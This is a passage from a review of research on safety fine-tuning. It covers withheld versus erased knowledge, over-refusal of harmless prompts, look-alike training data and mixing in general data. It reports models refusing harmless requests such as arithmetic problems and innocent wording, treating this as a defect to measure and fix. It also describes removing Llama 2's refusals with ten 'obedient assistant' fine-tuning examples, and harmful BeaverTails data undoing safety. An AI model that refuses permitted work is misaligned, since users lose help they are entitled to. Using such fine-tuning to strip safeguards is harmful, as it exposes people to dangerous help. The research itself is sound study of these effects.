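At points throughout this training, Zheng and colleagues took a copy of the model, retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, and tested it on the other half. Questions about one person's birthday can't teach a model another person's, so a copy that had forgotten the second half should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. Almost all the lost accuracy was therefore due to knowledge being withheld, and perhaps four points were due to knowledge being erased.

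The early steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question-answering training had, which suggests they were undoing it. Later steps moved the weights in largely different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. The timing resembles the rapid collapse and slow erosion that Palit and colleagues found.

Zheng and colleagues then compared ways of preventing the loss. In every version below, the model learned the new people almost perfectly.

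| Training on the new people | Final accuracy on the old people |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11% |
| Practice questions that the model generated itself | 19% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44% |
| 20% of the old questions mixed in | 77% |
| 50% of the old questions mixed in | 81% |

Mixing in real examples of the old task worked far better than restricting which weights could change. The questions the model generated itself helped little because most were duplicates, badly formed or about facts it had made up.

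Their safety experiment reverses refusal training, because the ability that disappears is refusing. Llama 2 7B Chat initially refused every request in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model then brought its safety score back to about 99%.

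This is weaker evidence of stored ability than the biography test, where the retraining examples did not contain the answers to the test questions. Here the examples in effect supplied the answer, because any refusal counts as a correct response to AdvBench. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also score close to 100%, and Xie and colleagues' ten-example models did refuse many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

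Freezing the bottom six layers during the obedience training kept the jailbreak rate at about 1%, compared with nearly 100% without freezing. Freezing three layers left it at 80%. Freezing six layers also made it harder to teach the model new facts, reducing the success rate in a knowledge-editing test from 62% to 51%. These experiments do not show whether freezing would protect mathematics or general knowledge during training on refusals.

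### The answers behind refusals

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for withheld knowledge of what people in a country think. They put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people surveyed in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Most of the models had been through full post-training, which uses a much wider range of data than refusals alone.

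The questions fall into three tiers. The 47 benign questions cover topics such as the importance of family, and the 788 moderate ones concern values that safety training does not usually target. The 29 sensitive questions cover topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. An answer scores 1 if it matches the country's survey average and 0 if it differs from that average by the full length of the scale. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

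The next table shows how the OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights responded to the sensitive questions at different points in its training, when prompted to imagine being a citizen of the country.

| Stage | Questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

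The pretrained model already failed to answer a fifth of the questions, so refusals began to rise only after SFT. They then almost quadrupled, while the answers the model did give became no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", in which training blocks an answer the model has already formed.

However, accuracy on accepted questions can hold up even when a model is losing knowledge. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 70 right. After further training, it would get only 60 right if it answered them all, but it refuses 25, including 20 that it would have got wrong. It answers the other 75 and gets 55 right, or 73%. Its accuracy on accepted questions has risen by three points, although it knows the answers to ten fewer questions.

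A partial solution is to score only the questions a model answered at every stage. On these, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score rose from 0.513 before post-training to 0.581 after DPO, so a change in which questions it answered can't explain the gain. But this set excludes every question the model began to refuse, and those are the ones whose answers training might have erased.

When a model refused a question, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to each point on the answer scale just as it began its refusal. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate a weighted average answer. To check the method, they applied it to questions that the models had answered, and the most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time.

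On the sensitive questions, the implied answers were slightly more accurate when a model refused than when it answered, by 0.025 on average. This small gap disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive. Reversing the order of the scale changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap, so Zahraei and colleagues use the measure only for averages over many questions. Human annotators also found that 27% of a sample of 500 refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Leaving out such replies raised the gap to 0.030.

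The measurement makes it plausible that the models still had reasonable answers to the questions they refused, but it does not directly test whether the ability was erased. That would require comparing the option probabilities for the same questions before and after the training that introduced the refusals.

Changing a model's internal activations can switch off refusal. Zahraei and colleagues found cases where Tülu 3 8B, after DPO, answered a question about one country but refused it about another. When they copied activations from the answered case into the refused one, the model answered in 42 of 48 cases. Copying in the other direction turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The cases came from just eight questions. The copied activations may also have carried over the first country's answer, so the new answers weren't necessarily right for the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a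 direction associated with refusal reduced refusals from 3 in 20 to none, but that is too few cases to prove much.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that blocking and partial erasure probably occur together, with blocking the larger effect on the 29 sensitive questions. On nine of those questions, most of them about gender equality, the models answered readily but badly, so there was little accurate knowledge to unblock.

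### How to tell the cases apart

Four tests help to separate withheld ability from erased ability, and each can mislead by itself.

| Test | Result that suggests withholding | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers | Refusals and unreadable replies account for most of the loss | The model may not know the answers it refuses to give |
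| Score the probability of each option | The score stays near its original level | The result can depend on the order and labels of the options |
| Retrain briefly on a few old examples, then test on different ones | The score returns quickly | Retraining may teach the ability afresh |
| Measure unrelated skills | Skills that the model shows on other prompts survive | Erasure can be selective too |

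Counting refusals separately matters because a benchmark may otherwise record them as another kind of result. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives an example from consistency tests. If a model refuses a question however it is worded, its replies don't vary, and careless scoring would rate them as perfectly reliable.

Averages can also hide forgetting when a model loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon and colleagues therefore record whether the model answered each question correctly before and after training. Some of these changes come from guessing. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 60%, their method attributes right-to-wrong changes on about 4% of the questions to luck. They also point out that a right-to-wrong change may mean only that the prompt no longer elicits the answer. For example, after further training on code, some models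 answered a question about the US president and then continued with program code. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. This test takes less compute than retraining because it doesn't change the weights.

For refusal-only training, the evidence that the model still has the ability but withholds it is strong on MMLU and much weaker on reasoning. Llama's 13-point fall on MATH-500 could come from refusals, skipped steps or worse mathematics. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, more frequent refusals probably did not cause the LIMO model's drop in performance, since that model became no safer.

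A researcher could easily adapt the biography test by taking Llama after refusal-only training, retraining it briefly on MMLU questions from half of the subjects, and testing it on the other half. Training on law questions teaches a model very little chemistry, so a return to the original chemistry score would show that the knowledge had survived. Practice on algebra may improve geometry, so for mathematics the researcher would also need to give the original model the same retraining, to see how much of any gain was new learning.

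### When an incoherent model looks safe

A model may do well on a safety test because it can no longer write a sensible reply and so can't give much help with a crime. After DPO on refusals alone, Mistral gave almost no harmful answers, but it also scored close to zero on MMLU and 2.04 out of ten on MT-Bench. Its safety score could mean that it had learned to recognise harmful requests, had begun to refuse everything or had stopped making sense.

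Automatic judges can also make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four small chat models on harmless tasks, then tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. One task, ARC, consists of school science questions that the model answers with a single letter. Some of the models trained on it began to answer harmful prompts with single letters too, and the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Qwen3 8B's measured harmful-response rate was 6.8% before training and 35.8% in the version that did best on ARC.

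The type of judge affects the results even when the replies make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained the models on general instructions and compared Llama Guard, which checks for harm, with a judge that checks only whether the model complied. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a reply can engage with a harmful request without giving dangerous help. In the smallest model, compliance rose during training while measured harm fell.

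They recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies, measured by a separate language model, alongside any safety score. High perplexity can indicate incoherent text. Perplexity would not reveal blanket refusal, though, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is fluent. Detecting blanket refusal also requires giving the model harmless prompts and checking that its answers are useful.

### What can be repaired

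If a model is only withholding an ability, a developer may be able to restore it easily. A few old examples can be enough, as in the biography experiments, and sometimes a different prompt helps. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models how an average citizen of a country would respond, instead of asking them to imagine being one, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. Changing the prompt doesn't fix knowledge that is missing or wrong. For that, the developer has to train the model on data that contains the correct information or go back to the weights from before the damage.

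Withheld ability doesn't always return with more training. In one experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall kept declining until they edited the model's weights.

Easy recovery is also a drawback for safety. If training only blocks harmful answers, the knowledge behind them is still available to anyone who can undo the block. Zheng and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals with just ten examples.

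Knowledge that a model withholds is still lost to someone who just wants an answer. Most users can't retrain the model or edit its activations, and they can't tell that it could have answered. The loss can also be uneven. Among the 16 countries that Zahraei and colleagues studied, Palestine had both the most accurate answers to sensitive questions and the highest refusal rate, at 35.2%.

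## Refusals triggered by innocent wording, and harmless look-alikes as a remedy

When a model refuses a request it could answer, something in the prompt has triggered the refusal. Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video may include "can you help me" and mention making a video and endorsing a product. Refusal-only training pairs all of this wording with a refusal, and no example shows the model that the deception is the only reason to refuse.

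### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test for refusals triggered by innocent wording, and it predates most of the training studies. It contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also includes 200 harmful contrasts, made with small edits ("kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process"), to catch models that answer everything.

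The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. It did worst on questions where the context made a violent word safe, such as how to kill someone in Call of Duty, and fully refused 24 of those 25. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals to 14%. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words instead of the whole request. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful prompts during Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. They also suggested training on contrasting examples, which later teams tried.

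Changing one word can reverse a refusal. In an example from *EVOREFUSE* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused a question about how to "bomb" a school test but answered when "fail" replaced "bomb". Some models mostly avoid this kind of over-refusal, however. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues put 340 similar harmless questions to four newer models. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% wholly or partly and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, but Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused 27%.

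### Removing the harm from harmful prompts

Xue and colleagues tested whether a model learns to refuse the harmless parts of its training prompts. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the extraction with a different random seed. They call each resulting prompt a refusal trigger.

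One training prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Its trigger asks how to get documents from the cabinet "legally and securely", so GPT-4o may add reassuring words as well as remove harmful ones. The team then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused each version after SFT, where $\alpha$ is the weight on refusals in the mixed objective.

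| Version | Filing-cabinet example | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | With harmless data ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Get documents from the cabinet legally and securely | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | The same request in other words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | The request without "legally" | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | Get documents safely from an office, with no cabinet | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

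After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything in the table, so those results can't show whether it was reacting to triggers or simply refusing everything. The results with harmless data are more informative, because the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training prompts. The same pattern appeared without harmless data in a second experiment, which trained Llama 2 on refusals that begin with a few compliant words. That model refused 94.73% of the triggers but only 61.85% of the level 3 versions.

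Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal states. They gave the refusal-only Llama 2 ordinary questions from a chat collection called Koala, and for each one found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar states in the model's later layers. Questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than questions it answered were. This fits the theory, but triggers share much of their content with the harmful prompts they come from, so the refused questions may have been close to those prompts as well. The test did not compare the two distances.

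### 248 look-alikes against 22,000 general examples

If the harmless parts of harmful prompts cause the refusals, a developer can pair those parts with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues built 248 such examples and used them as the harmless half of the training data. They compared this set with Alpaca, a general instruction set of about 22,000 examples. The GSM8K result mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, in which both starting models were "uncensored" versions.

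The first five columns of figures in the next table give the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the last two give the percentage of harmful prompts not refused. Lower is better in every column. JBB-harmless contains the harmless counterparts of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and SQL-1K contains database tasks.

| Model | Harmless data | Koala | JBB-harmless | GSM8K | SQL-1K | OR-Bench (hard) | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
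|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 5.00 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 16.83 | 85.71 | 84.55 |
| | Alpaca | 57.22 | 96 | 95.75 | 99.1 | 99.85 | 1.36 | 0 |
| | Trigger-matched | 21.11 | 56 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 59.21 | 7.95 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | 3.33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10.39 | 90.67 | 87.88 |
| | Alpaca | 43.33 | 90 | 30.40 | 74.1 | 99.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | Trigger-matched | 15.00 | 75 | 0 | 0.8 | 51.55 | 4.85 | 3.64 |

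With the matched examples, Llama refused fewer than 1% of the arithmetic problems instead of nearly 96%. Qwen's refusals fell from 30.4% to none. Both models complied with a few more harmful requests than with Alpaca, but far fewer than before training.

The matched examples helped less with the prompts they most resemble. Llama still refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests and 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and Qwen refused 75% and 52%. Perhaps the examples taught the models to look for signs of harm, which borderline requests often seem to contain and arithmetic problems don't. Xue and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the database tasks, where words such as "inject" and "drop" have a clear technical meaning.

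The gap between the two sets is partly due to how badly the models did with Alpaca. Lu and colleagues also took their general examples from Alpaca, but their Llama 3 8B refused 41% of the OR-Bench prompts, against 99.85% here. The starting models and training set-ups differed, and the balance between refusals and helpful answers may have differed too. The comparison shows that 248 matched examples can work very well, but it probably makes general data look worse than it usually is.

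Comparing the matched sets gives better evidence that similarity matters. When the harmless examples came from the level 2 rewordings, Llama refused 54.56% of the Koala questions, almost as many as with Alpaca, and with level 3 it refused 60.34%. These sets came from the same triggers, so they should have been about the same size. It is surprising that dropping one detail from each prompt could more than double the refusals, and the result needs repeating. Llama also complied with fewer harmful SORRY-Bench requests after training on the less similar sets (3.46% and 4.23%) than after training on the more similar one (7.95%).

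The matched examples also helped beyond uncensored models and plain SFT. Llama 2, which still had its safety training, refused 51.18% of GSM8K problems after training on Alpaca and refusals with compliant openings, but only 0.99% with the matched examples. Reinforcement learning caused no arithmetic refusals with either set, but the matched examples still cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%. However, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model complied with rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

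All of these figures come from counting refusal keywords, so a low refusal rate on GSM8K shows that the model attempted the problems but not whether it solved them. Keyword matching can also misclassify an answer as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that theirs marked GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear".

### Training a model to refuse political manipulation

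A developer may want a model to refuse only some requests within a subject. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation while still answering factual political questions. Their main refusal set paired about 40,000 harmful political prompts with refusals that the model itself was instructed to write. After one attempt per prompt, a fifth of the prompts had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut that share to 0.2%.

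Four passes of training on these refusals raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. They also raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 2% to 74%, though most of those questions have nothing to do with politics. Training on its own refusals evidently did not stop the model from refusing far too often. With ThinkSafe, which adds harmless prompts with answers, the same model refused 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions.

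Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training prompts were all political. This drop may reflect indiscriminate refusal rather than a broad gain in safety, since a model that refuses three quarters of XSTest's harmless questions can be expected to refuse most harmful requests too. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain largely reversed the drop. The next table gives percentages after twelve passes, with slightly different refusal sets in some rows.

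| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Factual political prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe responses on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Refusals, SafeChain prompts and answers | 79.5 | 53.0 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| The same, plus factual political questions | 82.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Refusals, SafeChain prompts with the model's own answers | 76.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 20.6 |

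The factual political questions come from pairs of prompts that share a subject but make different requests. For example, a question about the Australian Border Force's part in the country's 2020 refugee policy is paired with a request to condemn the force. Training on about 5,000 of these factual questions cut refusals of similar held-out questions from 53.0% to 4.6% but made no difference on XSTest. Results were similar for a DeepSeek model, whose refusals of factual political questions fell from 82.0% to 28.7% while its XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The examples taught the models which political requests to answer but did not make them better at judging harmless requests on other subjects.

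This gain came with only a small drop in refusals of harmful requests. In a version with four passes, adding the factual questions cut their refusal rate from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful partners fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Repeating some runs with a second random seed changed the main measures by at most eight points, so the large drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

The source of the harmless answers mattered too. After four passes, the XSTest refusal rate was 15.2% with SafeChain's answers and 5.2% with the model's own verified answers to almost the same prompts. Unsafe responses rose modestly. This fits the evidence that familiar answers change a model less, though the team checked only the model's own answers, not SafeChain's.

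The team also built FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 harmless look-alikes in 18 categories, such as "shoot" in a competitive game and "morphine" in a chemistry course. Training with FakeHarm led to far fewer XSTest refusals than training on refusals alone. Its effect on safety is unclear, because the paper reports a fall in unsafe responses in its text but a rise in a figure caption. López-Ávila and colleagues did not test mathematics or general knowledge, so their experiments give no evidence about other losses of ability.

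### Look-alikes and general ability

Three other studies measured general ability as well as over-refusal. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built about 16,000 look-alikes. One model wrote prompts designed to seem harmful, another judged whether they were, and the team kept only prompts that at least one language model refused. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 look-alikes. The general examples evidently included some refusals, since models trained on them alone refused most harmful requests.

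In *STAR-1*, which introduced the dataset of policy-based refusals, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that their models refused many XSTest questions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found the same problem in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose refusals rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after STAR-1 training. To reduce such refusals, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the 1,000 harmful training requests into harmless variants, and kept 915 that had suitable answers from DeepSeek-R1.

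Lu and colleagues tried a simpler approach and added XSTest's 250 harmless questions, with answers, to their usual mix of Alpaca examples and refusals. The table shows percentages for each model without and with these look-alikes.

| Study and model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 77 (OR-Bench) | 92 → 95 | MMLU 68.5 → 68.6; GSM8K 68.6 → 72.6 |
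| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 45 → 65 (OR-Bench) | 95 → 96 | MMLU 52.2 → 54.0; GSM8K 51.3 → 51.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, average of two models | 69 → 78 (XSTest) | 94 → 90 | Reasoning 56.3 → 57.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72 → 69 (OR-Bench) | 72 → 77 | MMLU 59 → 59 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 34 → 53 (OR-Bench) | 95 → 95 | MMLU 71 → 72 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 59 → 59 (OR-Bench) | 93 → 91 | MMLU 61 → 60 |

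General ability hardly changed in any of these comparisons. The largest gain was four points on GSM8K, and the smallest FalseReject model, with half a billion weights, lost about two points on both ability tests.

The FalseReject figures need some care because the team counted a cautious partial answer as helpful when the prompt was harmless and as safe when the prompt was harmful. Most FalseReject training answers take roughly that form, explaining the safe reading of a request and warning about the unsafe one. A model that learned to answer everything this way could score close to 100% on both measures without telling harmful and harmless prompts apart.

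Lu and colleagues' results are the main evidence that look-alikes don't always work. Their models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest questions after training on them. Their training set had one look-alike for every four refusals, so look-alikes made up only about 1% of it, and they weren't based on the harmful prompts in the set. Chen and colleagues used one look-alike for every two refusals, and their models came to prefer answering look-alikes. Xue and colleagues apparently used about one per refusal.

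Matching the look-alikes to the harmful prompts isn't always enough either. Wang and colleagues had nearly one matched variant per refusal, but the share of XSTest questions answered rose by only nine percentage points.

*EVOREFUSE* found larger effects in Llama 3.1 8B, though it reports no tests of general ability. SFT on safety data alone raised XSTest refusals from 11% to 47%. Adding look-alikes cut them to between 6% and 10%, depending on which of four sets the team used, but also reduced the safety gain. The model refused 53% of jailbreak prompts in one collection before SFT, 81% after SFT on safety data alone, and 70% to 74% with look-alikes added.

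### Which differences between examples matter

The evidence favours training on examples close to the line between what a model should refuse and what it should answer. More recipes or train timetables may do little to show a model why it should refuse one request about a filing cabinet and answer another. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that the harmless prompts most likely to be refused lie near harmful ones in the model's internal states, and used that position to select prompts that random sampling would miss.

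Harmless look-alikes for one kind of harmful request don't always reduce over-refusal on other kinds. In the political experiments, five thousand factual political questions fixed over-refusal in politics but left XSTest refusals unchanged. A similar number of harmless SafeChain prompts had greatly reduced XSTest refusals. A developer therefore needs look-alikes for each kind of harmful request in the training set, and enough of them relative to the refusals.

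Look-alikes have done much less to restore abilities that a model has lost in other ways. The two averages in Wang and colleagues' results match those of their 7- and 8-billion-weight models, which scored 58.4% on reasoning before any safety training. If the averages come from those models, STAR-1 lowered their reasoning score by 2.1 points and the look-alikes recovered 0.9. The harmless examples in R1-ACT reduced over-refusal but did not protect reasoning. Look-alikes are worth trying first when a model refuses arithmetic problems, but there is little evidence that they help when it attempts the problems and gets them wrong.

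## Mixing in general data: how much, which kind and in what order

Developers usually add general data to protect skills such as mathematics, which look-alikes do little to restore. But too much general data can weaken the safety training, as it did when Mou and colleagues increased the number of OpenOrca examples.

### Six mixtures for a Brazilian model

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion weights. After ordinary instruction tuning on 291,223 examples, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Three attempts at DPO failed, two of them on an earlier version of the model. In one attempt, the model came to prefer the refusal in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO can make a refusal much more likely relative to a harmful answer without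 making it the model's most likely output.

The team then ran supervised fine-tuning with LoRA for three epochs on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data. For v2, they raised the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which gave 1,539 refusals, but kept the general data at 200 examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

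| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

The paper reports the general share for v3 as 48.7%, but its counts give 50.2%. Restoring the share of general data halved over-refusal. The v3 model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so for v4 the team added more helpful answers, repeating good replies to such requests. This halved over-refusal again with only 135 extra examples.

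These versions came from trial and error, so Menezes and colleagues then ran a controlled scan. They kept the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers and trained six models with general data making up between 10% and 60% of the mixture. The numbers of general examples in the table are calculated from those shares.

| General share | General examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
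|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 100% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 455 | 100% | between 14.7% and 32.4% |
| 30% | 780 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 1,213 | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 1,819 | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 2,729 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The paper plots the over-refusal rates at shares of 20% and 30% but doesn't give the numbers. The 14.7% is calculated backwards from a combined score, and the rate at 20% must lie between the rates at the neighbouring shares because over-refusal fell steadily up to a share of 50%.

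With 16 harmful prompts, 34 harmless ones and one training run per mixture, only the broad trend is reliable. A model that refuses all 16 harmful prompts could have a true refusal rate as low as 81%, by the usual 95% interval. The drop from 11 refused harmless prompts to 2 is probably real, since the intervals for those two results (19% to 49% and 2% to 19%) barely overlap. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, and separate runs can easily differ by that much. By the paper's counts, v4 had almost the same mixture as the model with a 50% share, yet it refused four harmless prompts instead of two.

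Menezes and colleagues recommend a general-data share of about 40%, the lower end of what they call a knee point between 40% and 50%. They base this on the harmonic mean of safety and compliance with harmless requests, which is 92.5 at 40% and 90.7 at 50%. The same formula gives 90.9 at 60%, slightly more than at 50%, so these results don't show that a developer should stop at 50%. The team treats the knee point as exploratory.

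The scan kept the number of refusals fixed, so raising the share of general data also enlarged the training set, from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. The model with the most general data therefore took more than twice as many training steps as the one with the least. Repeating the scan at a constant total size would separate the effect of the share from the effect of training set size, though it would then change the number of refusals.

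In larger tests, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A manual check of the harmful prompts it didn't refuse found only one real failure.

There is much less evidence on general ability, because the scan measured only refusals. For v4, the share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction fell from 27.8% before safety training to 22.2% afterwards. The paper's scores for this test are all multiples of 1/36, so the drop was probably two prompts out of 36, although v4 also scored slightly lower on three related measures. Its average mark for conversation rose from 2.54 to 2.67 out of ten, and its classification scores didn't change. On three multiple-choice exams it scored at about the level of guessing before and after, so those exams could not have detected a loss of knowledge. LoRA may also have limited the damage. The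 scan is therefore good evidence that general data reduces over-refusal in a small model, but it provides almost no evidence of how much general data is needed to protect other skills.

### Shares of examples and shares of tokens

A general share of 50% sounds like an even balance, but refusals are usually much shorter than other answers. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens and a general answer has 200. Then 1,539 refusals beside 1,700 general answers make up 48% of these examples but only 12% of their tokens:

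$$\frac{1539 \times 30}{1539 \times 30 + 1700 \times 200} = \frac{46{,}170}{386{,}170} \approx 0.12.$$

Which share matters depends partly on how the training software averages the loss. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, refusals are weighted by their 12% share of tokens. If it averages within each example first and then across examples, they are weighted by their 48% share of examples.

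The opening of an answer complicates this. A model largely decides whether to refuse in the first few tokens, and each example has one opening, however long it is. When the software averages over tokens, every opening token has the same weight, so refusals supply 48% of the training signal on how to begin an answer. When it averages within examples, the first token of a 30-token refusal has a weight of 1/30 and the first token of a 200-token answer has a weight of 1/200. Refusals then supply 86% of that signal:

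$$\frac{1539/30}{1539/30 + 1700/200} \approx 0.86.$$

Over-refusal may therefore depend more on the number of examples of each kind, while keeping skills that need long answers, such as mathematical reasoning, may depend more on the number of tokens. With the same invented lengths, the 200 general answers in v2 would have made up 46% of the combined refusal and general tokens, yet v2 still refused half of the harmless prompts. That fits the idea about over-refusal, though the real lengths could be quite different. Developers could help by publishing token counts and how they averaged the loss.

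### A few refusals in a broad set

Many developers instead start with a large set of ordinary tasks and want to know how few safety examples they can add. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early experiment that kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The model's helpfulness, as scored by Meta's own reward model, did not fall notably, though safety data never exceeded about a tenth of the total. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), adding a few hundred safety examples to general instruction data made the model's answers less harmful and hardly changed an automatic measure of helpfulness. On XSTest, however, human annotators often preferred the answers of the model without safety data, because the safety-trained versions had begun to refuse harmless questions.

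Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples are worth including when there is room for only a few. They used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, plus between 50 and 1,000 from the safety set introduced by the 2023 study. That set contains four kinds of example, because its prompts can be harmful or harmless and its answers may or may not be refusals. When they added 50 examples of a single kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The 20,000 general examples already supplied diversity, so this result does not count against diverse data.

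The team's best all-round method used only such refusals and drew equally from each category of harm. The table compares it with random selection from the whole safety set. The last two columns give the harmful-response rate on SALAD-Bench prompts that contain an attack.

| Safety examples added | Share of training set | Random selection | Refusals balanced by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | about 58% |
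| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

A share of just over 1% removed most of the harmful answers, and quadrupling it removed only a few more. Careful selection was worth roughly 50 examples at the low end: 150 selected refusals did about as well as 200 random examples would have. From 350 examples upwards the difference was small compared with the variation between random samples. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose as the team added safety examples, so going from 250 to 1,000 bought a little safety with a loss of usefulness. (The paper's abstract gives the extra data behind its headline result as 0.05%, but 100 examples beside 20,000 is 0.5%.)

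### When safety examples do harm

When safety examples make up a small share of the training data, each one has more influence, which is a problem if some of them are bad. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions, code and translation, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers on three tests.

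For Llama 3 8B, the average harmful-response rate was 20.2% after training on the tasks alone. Adding random examples from a safety set called Aegis cut it to 7.5%, while adding random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, probably because BeaverTails includes answers that comply with harmful requests. One of the examples that the team's method ranked lowest goes along with a question about slipping an insect into someone's food. About a hundred random examples from BeaverTails, in a training set of ten thousand, undid much of the model's earlier safety training.

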